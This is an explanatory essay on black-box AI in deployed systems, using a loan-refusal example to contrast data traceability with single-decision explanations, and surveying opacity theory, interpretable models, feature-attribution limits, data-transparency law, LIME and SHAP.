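# Black-box AI: what explanations and data traceability can deliver in deployed systems

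## What it means to call an AI system a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs a person can see but whose workings are hidden from them or too hard for them to understand. Today the term mostly refers to machine-learning systems, in which software derives the rules from large numbers of examples instead of engineers writing them. Such systems score loan applicants, sort CVs and answer questions in plain language. Critics complain that nobody can tell why these systems produce the outputs they do. Vendors tend to reply that their AI is transparent and their data traceable.

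Explaining a decision means saying why a system produced a particular output in a particular case, while tracing data means following records back to where the data came from and what people did to it along the way. The word "transparency" covers both. *Transparency and Explainability*, an introduction from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, gives the word two meanings. It can mean that a person can see how and why a model performed as it did, or that a process is open to inspection and free from secrets. A company can offer one kind of transparency without the other.

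A hypothetical but ordinary case shows the difference. A lender buys a credit model from a vendor, the company that builds or sells the system. The lender is the deployer, the company that uses it on people. The model takes in facts about an applicant and returns a score, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below a set threshold. It refuses a woman who thinks she should have received the loan. She wants to know why, and whether the refusal was a mistake.

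### From radar sets to credit scores

The term "black box" comes from radar work in the Second World War, as the historian Peter Galison explains in an interview, Najafi and Galison's *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003). It referred to a circuit in a box that performed in a certain way, which people could use without knowing how the circuit was laid out. Not having to know was convenient for them, but Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had no choice. He wanted to predict where an enemy plane would be when an anti-aircraft shell reached it, up to 20 seconds after firing, and he couldn't find out what the pilot intended. So he treated pilot and plane as a single machine and extrapolated from its recent movements. His device never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, but the approach contributed to cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. Elizabeth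 Petrick's *Building the Black Box* (2020) describes what the early cyberneticians did with the idea.

The fullest early treatment is a chapter of W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). An engineer is given a sealed box with input and output terminals and has to deduce what he can about its contents. Ashby mentions a secret bomb-sight that had gone wrong, which someone had to decide whether to send for repair or scrap without opening it. The engineer records the inputs and outputs at each moment, then looks for regularities. Ashby calls this record a protocol and holds that an experimenter can learn whatever re-coding it yields, "all that, and nothing more".

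In his example, a box has two input settings and four output states, which makes eight combinations. After 17 recorded steps, the experimenter knows what follows seven of them, because each led to the same result every time it occurred. The eighth never occurred, so the experimenter does not know what follows it.

The refused applicant has much less to work with than Ashby's engineer, because her protocol has only one line, recording one application and one refusal. The lender has thousands of lines and can look for patterns. The vendor can inspect the model itself, though it may not understand everything it finds. The same model is therefore a black box to a different degree for each of them. Opacity, the lack of knowledge that makes a system a black box, is always relative to a person and a question. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026)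 makes a similar point, that opacity depends on the user as well as on the system.

In *The Black Box Society*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2015) used the engineers' term to criticize credit raters, search engines and banks, which collect intimate details about people and turn them into scores and rankings that those people cannot examine. A bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, he writes, and the borrower will never understand exactly how the rater calculated it. Pasquale also noted that "black box" can mean the recording device in a plane or a train, which he used as an image of surveillance. This second meaning also fits the vendors' argument, since a flight recorder leaves a trail that somebody can follow afterwards, roughly as traceable data would.

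Pasquale defined opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility", remediable because, on his account, firms keep boxes shut on purpose. They block access, bind people to silence by law, or give an investigator who gets in 30 million pages to search. He thought secrecy mattered more than complexity at technology companies. That was a reasonable view of search rankings and news feeds in 2015, but it fits today's large models badly. IBM's *What is black box AI?*, a vendor's own account, distinguishes boxes that developers close deliberately from "organic black boxes", which are so complex that even their creators do not fully understand them.

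### Three sources of opacity

People who call an AI system a black box may be making quite different complaints. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) lists several, including unpredictability, lack of justification, the public's lack of technical training, and the size of the calculations. Most later writers use the classification from Jenna Burrell's 2016 article, which names three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical training, and the scale and complexity of learned models.

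A vendor may refuse to reveal which facts about an applicant its model uses, even if its engineers know. A contract, a statute or a court could remedy this secrecy by compelling disclosure. According to *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016), this kind of opacity will probably be hard to remove because companies and governments have an interest in keeping it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) adds that removing it might not be desirable in some cases.

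Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, challenge two common justifications for keeping lending models secret. The first is that applicants would game the system. They argue that this is a serious risk only if the model relies on imperfect proxies for what the lender wants to know, applicants can change the disclosed facts easily enough to be worth the effort, and the change improves their scores without making them better borrowers. Someone who pays off debts after learning that debts count is not gaming the system. The second justification is that competitors would copy the model, but disclosure can be partial, and a regulator can see details that are withheld from rivals. The argument is about incentives and includes no measure of how often applicants cheat. Still, it places the burden of justifying secrecy on the firm, which seems right.

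Even if the vendor gave in and sent the applicant its source code, she probably would not understand the system any better. She lacks the training to interpret the code, and more disclosure would not provide it. *The Tyranny of Data?* proposes better education in computational thinking and independent experts who advise the people affected. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* suggests that an explanation in ordinary words would also help.

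Even an expert may be unable to understand how a large enough model reaches its outputs. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes Burrell on the mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) reports that the largest current models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters. A person can understand how each part works and still be unable to follow all of them at once. IBM acknowledges that publishing the code of open-source models does not solve this problem.

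An interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, might help. So might a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. *The Tyranny of Data?* warned that interpretable models might be less accurate, while Cofone and Strandburg hold that the loss is often small. They also point out that using a complicated model is a choice. A credit model can be far smaller than a chatbot, so a vendor that says its credit model is too complex to explain is partly responsible for that complexity.

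Real systems often have more than one of these problems. Cofone and Strandburg quote the law professor Andrew Selbst and his co-authors on the black box of popular stories: "The black box is a trade secret. It's inscrutable. It's both." In such cases, removing one kind of opacity exposes the next. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), for example, classifies opacity differently, by whether it comes from power structures, the method of processing or the informational content itself. Burrell's classification has the practical advantage that each source of opacity points to a possible remedy, which is also why *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) borrows her approach for the oversight of AI by public institutions.

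### The life of a deployed system

None of the three sources has much to do with where the data came from. Following the credit model from its beginnings to the refusal helps show where data records become relevant.

Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who made them and on what terms someone obtained them. Data lineage is the record of what people and programs did to the data between collection and use, such as filtering, labelling and merging. Traceability is the ability to work backwards from an output or a model to the data and processing steps behind it. A single-decision explanation is an account of why the system gave a particular output in a particular case.

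| Stage | In the loan example | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Data sourcing | The vendor buys old loan files from banks and credit bureaus | Provenance of the training data |
| Processing | Staff drop incomplete files, merge the rest and label each loan "repaid" or "defaulted" | Lineage of the training data |
| Training | Software adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels | Lineage, if someone noted which version of the data went into which version of the model |
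| Deployment | The lender connects the model to its own systems and picks the cut-off score | The lender's log of model version and cut-off |
| Run-time data | The applicant fills in a form and the lender fetches her credit file | Provenance and lineage of that file; the explanation takes its contents as given |
| Decision | Her score falls below the cut-off and the lender refuses her | Single-decision explanation |

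An explanation of a credit decision describes how the trained model turned the applicant's data into a score, but not how the model was trained or where the data came from. It should also state the cut-off, which the lender, not the vendor, chooses. An applicant who scores 610 can be refused by one bank and given a loan by another.

A vendor that advertises traceable data may well mean the old loan files in the top rows of the table, which were used to train the model. The applicant's own credit file arrives much later, from a different supplier, through the lender. The vendor could therefore have perfect records of its training data but no record of the credit file entry that led to this application's rejection.

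Traceability is also harder for a single score than for a whole model. If the vendor kept lineage records, anyone with access can trace the model back to its dataset. Those records show that a particular loan file was used in training, but not how much it affected one applicant's score. Researchers have to estimate that effect, a task called training data attribution.

People outside a company mostly see these records as standard documents. A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose and contents, how its creators collected and labelled it, and which uses it suits. A model card gives a trained model's intended uses, test results (ideally broken down by group) and known limits. System cards describe the whole product around the model. Croissant is a format that makes a dataset's description readable by software, and the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research body, counts it among the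 signs of progress. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, in *Standardize and encourage information production*, wants some such documents to become standard practice and treats provenance as another type of information. A playbook from the Berkeley AI research lab BAIR likewise lists training data and provenance separately from documentation of models and systems. The separation is sensible because a datasheet is a summary by an interested party. It might usefully state that the vendor bought two million loan files from three bureaus, but it would not normally let anyone follow a single file from the bureau into the model.

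### Why neither kind of transparency yields the other

Complete records of training data cannot show why an AI system made a particular decision. Suppose a lender uses a model to refuse an applicant, and the vendor can show who supplied each of the two million training files, under what licence, and which employee labelled it. Those records describe what went into the model, but the reason for the refusal depends on what the model does with her application. Access to the model as well may not be enough. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), experts who examine the source code, the trained parameters and all the datasets can still find it difficult or impossible to see how these combine into a decision.

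Someone with access to the model can run it again with one fact changed and see whether the refusal becomes an approval, and some explanation methods work in much this way. This answer comes from probing the box, as Ashby's engineer would, without using the records of the training data. IBM, which sells AI governance software, lists audit trails among the features of such tools but acknowledges that governance "might not make a black box transparent".

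Suppose a vendor sells a lender a simple points system, which allows the best possible explanation of a decision. Every applicant starts with 700 points. A default on the credit file subtracts 90, less than a year in the current job subtracts 15, and the lender refuses anyone below 620. An applicant with both scores 700 − 90 − 15 = 595 and is refused. Without the default, she would have scored 685 and received the loan. This explanation is complete and faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output.

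But the sum doesn't show that the default was hers. The bureau may have mixed her up with someone of the same name, which would not change the sum. The sum also doesn't show whether the bureau had any right to hold the entry, or whether the vendor lawfully obtained the loan files it used to work out that a default should subtract 90 points.

The two kinds of transparency are more useful together. The explanation identifies the one entry worth checking, and that entry's provenance shows who put it there. With only the explanation, she knows that the default mattered but not whom to ask for a correction. If she has only the provenance, she gets a long list of sources and could spend months correcting an old address that never affected her score.

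### What each party needs to know

The applicant needs the main reasons for the refusal, the facts about her that the lender used, and the source of any fact she disputes. The history of two million other people's loans is of little use to her. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, quoted by Cofone and Strandburg, write that individuals "cannot correct inaccurate decisions if they cannot see the incorrect data", or the reasoning and inferences behind the decision. If the facts are right, she needs to know what she could change before applying again.

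The training data may matter a good deal to the lender, since a model trained on mortgage borrowers in one country may do badly on people who want a car loan in another. The lender also needs error rates, known limits, warning when the vendor changes the model, and reasons it can give the people it refuses. It cannot easily find these out for itself. Cofone and Strandburg compare decision systems to credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge accurately even after using them. According to a comment quoted in NTIA's *Information flow*, developers are best placed to document what a model can and cannot do, and deployers can assess the risks of a specific use once they have that information. The US standards agency NIST recommends basing the decision to deploy on an assessment of the system in its context, which a lender can hardly make from sales material alone.

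The regulator is looking for patterns across decisions. Every refusal might come with a correct explanation while the model wrongly refused one group twice as often as another, and no applicant could tell from her own letter. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore start with an "error profile", meaning the rates of wrong approvals and wrong refusals, both overall and for each significant group. A lender learns which approved borrowers default, but nobody learns which refused applicants would have repaid, so the number of wrong refusals is unknown. When outcomes are missing in this way, Cofone and Strandburg propose comparing decisions across groups, which anyone with the lender's files can do, and making the firm justify large disparities. The regulator may also need the data's provenance and lineage, to check that the vendor had the right to use the data and that the labels mean what the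 vendor claims.

A data owner may be a person whose old loan file went into the training set, or a company that compiled such files. Data owners want to know whether the training set includes their records, how the vendor got them, and on what terms. Even a faithful explanation of why the lender refused somebody else's application would not answer these questions. Data owners are often the worst served. ODI researchers looked at 54 AI systems from a database of AI incidents and found identifiable information about models and data for only a minority. Of the systems they could score, almost none had information about copyrighted material, personal information or data licences. Systems involved in public incidents are not a representative sample of the industry, but they are the ones people had most reason to ask about.

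## What theory says transparency can and cannot show

The theory of opaque computer programs draws heavily on the work of philosophers of science, whose early examples were mostly simulations of things like the climate. Scientists had written these programs themselves and still couldn't follow everything the programs did, so secrecy wasn't the problem.

### What it takes to know a process

Much of this literature starts from a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given human nature. Humphreys thought most simulations were essentially opaque to people because their calculations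 are too fast and complex for any individual or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

Knowing all the relevant elements of a system is a demanding standard, and a lot depends on what counts as relevant. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds trivial. A refused loan applicant can discover that the credit model used someone else's default without knowing every multiplication inside it. A system can therefore be essentially opaque by this definition and still give her the answer she needs.

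Keeping more records doesn't necessarily help. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water, which would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody would know how to find the temperature or the turbulence. A vendor that logged every calculation behind a refusal could likewise end up with a huge record in which nobody knew how to find the reason for it.

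In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects that accounts like this one attribute opacity to the observer's limits, although some opacity in simulations and machine learning has other causes. He may be right, but in practice the applicant still needs to know what she can find out.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, doubts that the speed of computation matters much to transparency. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, but a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. Size is the bigger obstacle. Checking a long program line by line might take more than a lifetime, and someone who managed it might still not know how the steps combine to produce the result.

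Creel splits transparency into three forms. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rules that turn an input into an output. Climate modellers lose some of it whenever they add a patch that makes the program work but has no principled justification. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and found coding errors unknown to their field. Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, including the hardware and the input data. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data of a balloon-borne telescope by flipping bits in its electronics, and reading the code would not reveal this.

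A person can have any one of these without the others. For example, an engineer can trace how every artificial neuron in a small network responds to a picture and still not know what rule the network has learned.

In the loan case, run transparency covers the credit file that the lender fetched for this application. Creel's example is a score that predicts reoffending from prior arrests. If police arrest people of one race more often for the same crimes, the score will be biased too. An investigator can't find this bias in the algorithm or the code, and has to know how the police gathered the arrest data. This is a good reason to ask for data records even from a vendor that has published its code.

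Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training and considers only the opacity that affects even skilled people. An applicant has to overcome secrecy and lack of training before facing that kind.

### From seeing to governing

Even if the applicant learned that the refusal rested on another woman's default, the lender might decline to reopen her case. Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018), which lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal, examines this gap between seeing a system and being able to change it.

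Several of the ten limits of transparency are about power. Exposure often works by shaming people, so it fails against organizations that can live with the shame. Ananny and Crawford's example is data brokers, who have withstood calls for transparency partly because facts about people are hard and often impossible to trace to their source once they enter the market. Transparency also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information.

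Transparency would have other limits even if everyone cooperated. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with full access to the system could not say precisely where the fault lay. Systems also change, so the code, training data and test data someone obtains may be out of date after the next update.

Ananny and Crawford would rather look across a system, at the people and institutions around the code, than inside it. They're vague about what an inspector should do. They also accept that accountability may require access to code, but argue that access isn't sufficient. An argument of this kind can't establish how often transparency fails in practice, but it does show why it's reasonable to expect anyone who proposes transparency to say who will use the information and what that person will have the power to do.

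### Interpretable models against explanations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for avoiding much of the problem by not building black boxes. In her account, explaining a black box usually means building a second model that imitates it. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so the imitation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a person with one case can't tell whether hers is among the errors.

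A simple model can closely match a system's outputs and still misrepresent how the system works. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, concluded that the scores depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Because race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, a model can predict the scores well using a variable that COMPAS itself doesn't use. Rudin's argument is about how COMPAS works, so an investigator would still have to compare outcomes to find out whether its errors fall more heavily on one group.

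COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin sets against it a model with three rules, which an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- If the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

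The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. It is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data, with similar false positive and false negative rates.

The shorter model also leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake. A judge who reads the three rules can also see that they leave out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves it out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

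Rudin considers two rules for high-stakes decisions. One would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would only require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and several co-authors later stated the first rule more strictly. The deployer would have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, which is much harder, since failing to find one doesn't prove that there isn't one. They expect that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions.

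Rudin argues that simple models can predict about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as the fields on a loan form, and calls the common belief that they predict less well a myth. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' predictive performance differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more by understanding its results and fixing the data. She also reports that she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. Her experience is broad, but it is one researcher's, and it doesn't extend to systems such as chatbots, which no one can yet replace with a few simple rules.

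Another objection is that interpretable models are harder to build, and Rudin largely agrees. They take more computation and expertise, and many organizations lack the staff to build them. She also admits that vendors have little to gain from a model simple enough for anyone to copy onto an index card. But she argues that avoiding flawed decisions about someone's liberty is worth the extra analyst time.

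COMPAS is also an awkward example for Rudin's purposes. Experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and it is a black box because it is secret. Rudin says it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison with CORELS therefore supports the case against secret models, and against needlessly long ones, more than the case against deep learning.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is also too broad. It holds for an explanation that tries to reproduce the whole model, but an explanation of a single decision can be true. Her own example is "if you had $1000 less debt, you would have qualified for the loan," which the lender can check by changing the debt and running the model again. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, and that such an explanation ignores relevant facts outside the database. These are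 fair objections to the explanation's usefulness, but they don't make it false. Creel makes the point more carefully, arguing that knowing one path through a program has some value but can't replace knowing the whole program. The applicant mostly needs to know the path that led to her own decision, while the regulator needs to know the rest of the program.

### What a feature score leaves open

Many popular explanation methods use feature attribution, which gives each feature (an input such as income) a number for its part in the output. They don't imitate the whole model or test changes one at a time. Two widely used examples are SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the actual one.

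Anyone who reads such a score wants to know what it implies. If a feature has a negative score, would raising it help? Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for many models a user can't answer better than by guessing. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output for a comparison group, called the baseline.
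- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up separate effects of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have these properties, which people usually count in their favour.

A made-up example with one feature, the number of open credit accounts, illustrates the problem. An applicant with four accounts scores 600, below the cut-off of 620. The baseline consists of two past applicants, one with two accounts and one with eight.

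| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with 2 accounts | 560 | 720 |
| Score with 4 accounts (the applicant) | 600 | 600 |
| Score with 8 accounts | 740 | 580 |
| Average over the baseline | 650 | 650 |
| Attribution to the number of accounts | −50 | −50 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to be 600 − 650 = −50 under both models. Assume that scores change linearly between the points in the table. Under Model A, opening a fifth account would raise the applicant's score to 635. Under Model B, closing an account would raise it to 660. She can't tell from the attribution which to do, and the wrong choice would lower her score.

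The theorem makes this general under two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes cases outside the range she is asking about. Second, the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near her with simple bent-line shapes further away. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can then build a model with any chosen behaviour near the applicant and any chosen attribution, by adjusting what it does elsewhere. It follows that every rule for reading an answer off the attribution obeys

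specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case success rate on models where the right answer is "yes", and specificity is its worst-case success rate on models where the right answer is "no". A coin toss already reaches the limit by scoring 0.5 on each.

The −50 correctly measures how far the applicant is from the baseline average, but that isn't what she wanted to know. The theorem is also about worst cases, and attributions might be more reliable for real models than for the ones in the proof. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval, and tested whether attributions showed which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Methods that use only the model's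 behaviour near the case, such as taking its slope there, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method worked well on images.

Using a simple model doesn't rule out wrong attributions either. For a family of one-feature curves far too simple for the main theorem to cover, the sign of the attribution is provably wrong between a quarter and half of the time.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The remedy it proposes, scoring features in groups, is also the method the paper promotes.

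Several options survive. If the model is linear, like a points system, the standard methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change, the slope is reliable. And anyone with access to the model can simply ask it, by running it many times with different values. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs it takes to detect that a single feature matters. With *n* random runs, the chance of catching a real effect is at least

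1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is the range of change to test, ε is the smallest effect worth catching and L is a limit on how steeply the model can change. There are no false alarms. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, for example, 22 runs give a 90% chance. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, and for ten features their example takes roughly 20,000 runs. A lender could do that overnight. An applicant who gets one answer per application could not.

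These results support much of Rudin's distrust of explanation tools, but they also show that someone with access can get reliable answers from a black box if the question is precise enough.

### Trust without understanding

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that people may trust the results of a computer simulation when the process that produces them is reliable, even if its workings are opaque. They call this view computational reliabilism. It applies an older idea in philosophy, that a belief is well founded if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán extends the view to algorithms in general and contrasts it with approaches that look for justification inside the algorithm. The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar argument about medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how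 it worked.

A lender has more reason to trust a black box that has predicted defaults well on 100,000 new loans than a readable model that nobody has tested. But somebody has to do the testing, and on the right cases. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that the people responsible for a system, and the public, can't just assume its results are correct when a mistake could have serious moral and legal consequences.

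Credit is a hard case for this view because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. Reliability is therefore hardest to establish for refusals, which are the decisions people complain about.

Humphreys later raised a different problem, about errors too rare to matter statistically but very serious when they happen. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 refusals are right. The lender can truthfully write to all 1,000 applicants that its model is 95% reliable, but the 50 it wrongly refused can do nothing with this information because everyone gets the same letter.

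A good test record doesn't answer a refused applicant's objection that she is owed reasons. The record gives the lender grounds to believe the score, but the lender has power over her, and without reasons she can't check whether it used that power on the right facts. Creel accepts that a system's record of success matters, but holds that the citizens it affects also need explanations, and cites European data protection law in support. Rudin adds that it isn't clear whether that law requires an explanation to be accurate, complete or faithful. One could accept reliabilism and still think the lender owes the applicant a faithful explanation. A lender might reasonably use a model it can't explain to decide which applications to read first, but still need one it can explain before it refuses anyone.

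### Which data disclosure serves which goal

Arguments about data transparency often skip the question of what the information is for. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, take it goal by goal. They write mainly about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and distinguish five levels of disclosure:

- **Descriptions:** the size and sources of the dataset, how the developer processed it, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material.
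- **Supply-chain facts:** who collected the data and how, what consent and licences they obtained, and who did the labelling and for what pay.
- **Membership access:** a yes or no answer to whether a given document is in the dataset.
- **Subset access:** part of the data, or a sample.
- **Full access:** the whole dataset.

Full access includes the descriptions and the ability to look for a document or draw a sample, but not the supply-chain facts, so the levels aren't fully cumulative. Someone with all two million loan files still couldn't tell from them whether the borrowers had consented or what the vendor paid its labellers.

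| Goal | Minimum disclosure | Difficulty in checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Know whether the data include personal information | Descriptions and supply-chain facts | Regulators may need the dataset itself, or have to wait for complaints |
| Find out whether one person's name and likeness are in the data | Membership access | A model that doesn't reveal them may still have trained on them |
| Find out whether a developer used a copyrighted work | Membership access | Checking the answer takes access to the data |
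| Confirm that the developer obtained licences | Supply-chain facts | Regulators may depend on complaints from owners |
| Judge how representative the data are | A large random sample, or full access | A developer could choose a flattering sample |
| Choose products made with fairly paid labour | Supply-chain facts | Customers have no way to check |

Shen and colleagues based the matching on judgement, not testing, but most of it is hard to dispute. It also shows what they call the specification gap, the difference between a transparency law's goals and the disclosures it requires. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including whether any of it is under copyright. A novelist who reads that a dataset contains copyrighted works still doesn't know whether it contains hers. To find out, she needs membership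 access, which none of the current policies Shen and colleagues examined requires.

The California law was originally more specific. Legislators changed its requirement from "a description" to "a high-level summary" in response to objections about trade secrets and feasibility, and they also let developers report the size of a dataset as a general range. These changes made the law easier to comply with but made the disclosures harder to use.

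Membership access is also limited because "in the dataset" is less precise than it sounds. A search for exact phrases misses paraphrases, translations and copies full of typing errors, so a negative result is not very informative until someone decides how close a match must be to count.

Even the right disclosure may not secure what people want from it, as the case of representative data shows. The EU's AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative", largely to prevent biased models. Shen and colleagues argue that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Suppose half of a lender's customers live in the countryside but only 20% of its training files come from there. If the developer counts each rural file four times, the two groups carry equal weight in training, and the unrepresentative dataset may still yield a fair model, unless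 the rural files are too few or too unusual to learn from. Conversely, a dataset of every arrest in a county represents arrests perfectly but carries over any bias in how the police made them. Regulators concerned about bias should therefore test the decisions a system makes.

### Why disclosure on paper may change little

A law could require disclosure of exactly the right information and still fail to obtain it. Shen and colleagues call this the enforcement gap and draw a comparison with the nutrition label, which campaigners for AI transparency often cite as a model.

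US food labels became widespread from 1973, and several federal agencies split responsibility for them. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers have no federal right to sue, but competitors do. The juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its pomegranate claims while another agency was investigating POM's own claims.

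If anything, the comparison makes AI disclosure look easier to verify than it is. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, but it cannot determine from a trained model whether somebody consented to the use of their data.

Enforcement also depends on who is responsible for it and how large the penalties are. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to a particular agency. California's attorney general could sue under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, whereas breaches of the AI Act's transparency provisions can bring penalties of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Shen and colleagues also point out a perverse incentive. A developer that honestly lists its copyrighted sources gives evidence to people who might sue it, so staying silent and paying a small fine may be cheaper.

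The last gap, which Shen and colleagues call the impact gap, is between accurate information and any change in what companies do. Readers have to understand the disclosure. Federal home loans in the US come with 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and haven't stopped predatory lending. Readers also need an alternative. If every model that writes good news copy has trained on copyrighted articles, a customer who objects can only go without. Finally, companies have to respond by improving, but changing the label may be easier. After US law required food makers to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty than leaving it out.

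Shen and colleagues would therefore write disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit groups who can interpret them for everyone else. That suits the refused applicant better than a label would, because she didn't choose the credit model and can't switch vendors. The vendor's customer is the lender.

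## Laboratory tests of explanations for single decisions

An explanation of a single decision is easier to check than most disclosures because anyone who can run the model can test whether the explanation is accurate. Researchers have run such tests for about a decade, usually on models they trained themselves on public datasets. They had full access to the models, which a refused loan applicant never gets, so their results are better evidence about explanation methods than about any lender's product.

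### Fitting a line near one case

LIME, one of the best-known methods, builds a simple model that imitates the black box only in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. For a piece of text, it works like this:

1. Treat the text as a list of words, each either present or absent.
2. Delete words at random to make thousands of variants.
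3. Run the black box on every variant and record the output.
4. Give more weight to variants that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few words in it to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²,

where f(z) is the black box's output for variant z and π(z) is the weight for closeness. With 5,000 variants, a laptop could explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds.

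The user chooses how fast the weights fall off with distance, and the explanation depends on that choice. In the earlier example about open credit accounts, Model B gives 720 points for two accounts, 600 for four and 580 for eight. For a numeric input like the number of accounts, the natural variants are nearby values. A line fitted to the scores at three, four and five accounts falls by 32.5 points per account, while a line fitted with equal weight to every whole number from two to eight falls by only 20.7. Both slopes still have the right sign, and under Model A both would be positive, so the applicant could learn from either one whether to open an account or close one, which she couldn't learn from the SHAP-style score of −50.

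Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model's output curves sharply even close to the case, no straight line will be faithful, though the user can measure how well the line fits the variants and report that figure with the explanation. They also note that some choices of parts can't explain a decision. For example, highlighting patches of a picture can't explain why a model labels sepia photos "retro", because the colour covers the whole picture.

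The most persuasive example in the LIME paper is a model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanations of single decisions exposed a fault in the dataset, but a person had to recognise that headers have nothing to do with religion. That person was a developer who could fix the data and retrain the model.

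### Dividing up the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. To see how its game-theory rule works, imagine that the features become known one at a time. Each new feature changes the score that an observer would expect. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

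The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and n is the total number of features. v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The factorial fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

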